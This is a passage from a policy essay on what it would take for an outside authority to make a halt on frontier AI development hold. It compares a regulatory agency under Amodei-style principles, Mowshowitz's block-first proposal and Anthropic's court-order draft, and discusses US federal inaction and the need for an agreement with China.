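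To make a halt hold, an outside authority would need power over training and internal use, and the ability to act on a high estimated risk before any harm was imminent. It would also need its own access to the evidence, since a company that wants to continue has little reason to volunteer the most damaging evidence. The penalty for disobeying would have to outweigh the value of the next model. Losing access to computing power might be enough, but a million-dollar fine would not.

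A law based on Amodei's principles comes closest to this. An agency would set the thresholds, could draw on evidence from embedded evaluators, and could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate. Much would depend on the agency's thresholds and how strong the required safeguards were.

Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model first and argue in court afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order first. Speed matters most for a model already in use, because it could do damage during the hearing. A large training run can take months, so a judge usually has time to hear both sides before it ends. Requiring a court's approval to halt training would be reasonable if the court could act on a high estimated risk without proof of imminent harm.

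The federal government has the most power to make a halt hold, but its present leaders show little wish to use it. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, and CNA reports that Trump dismissed the people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". An American law could stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI together, which would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival. Stopping Chinese developers would take an agreement with Beijing and some way to verify it.
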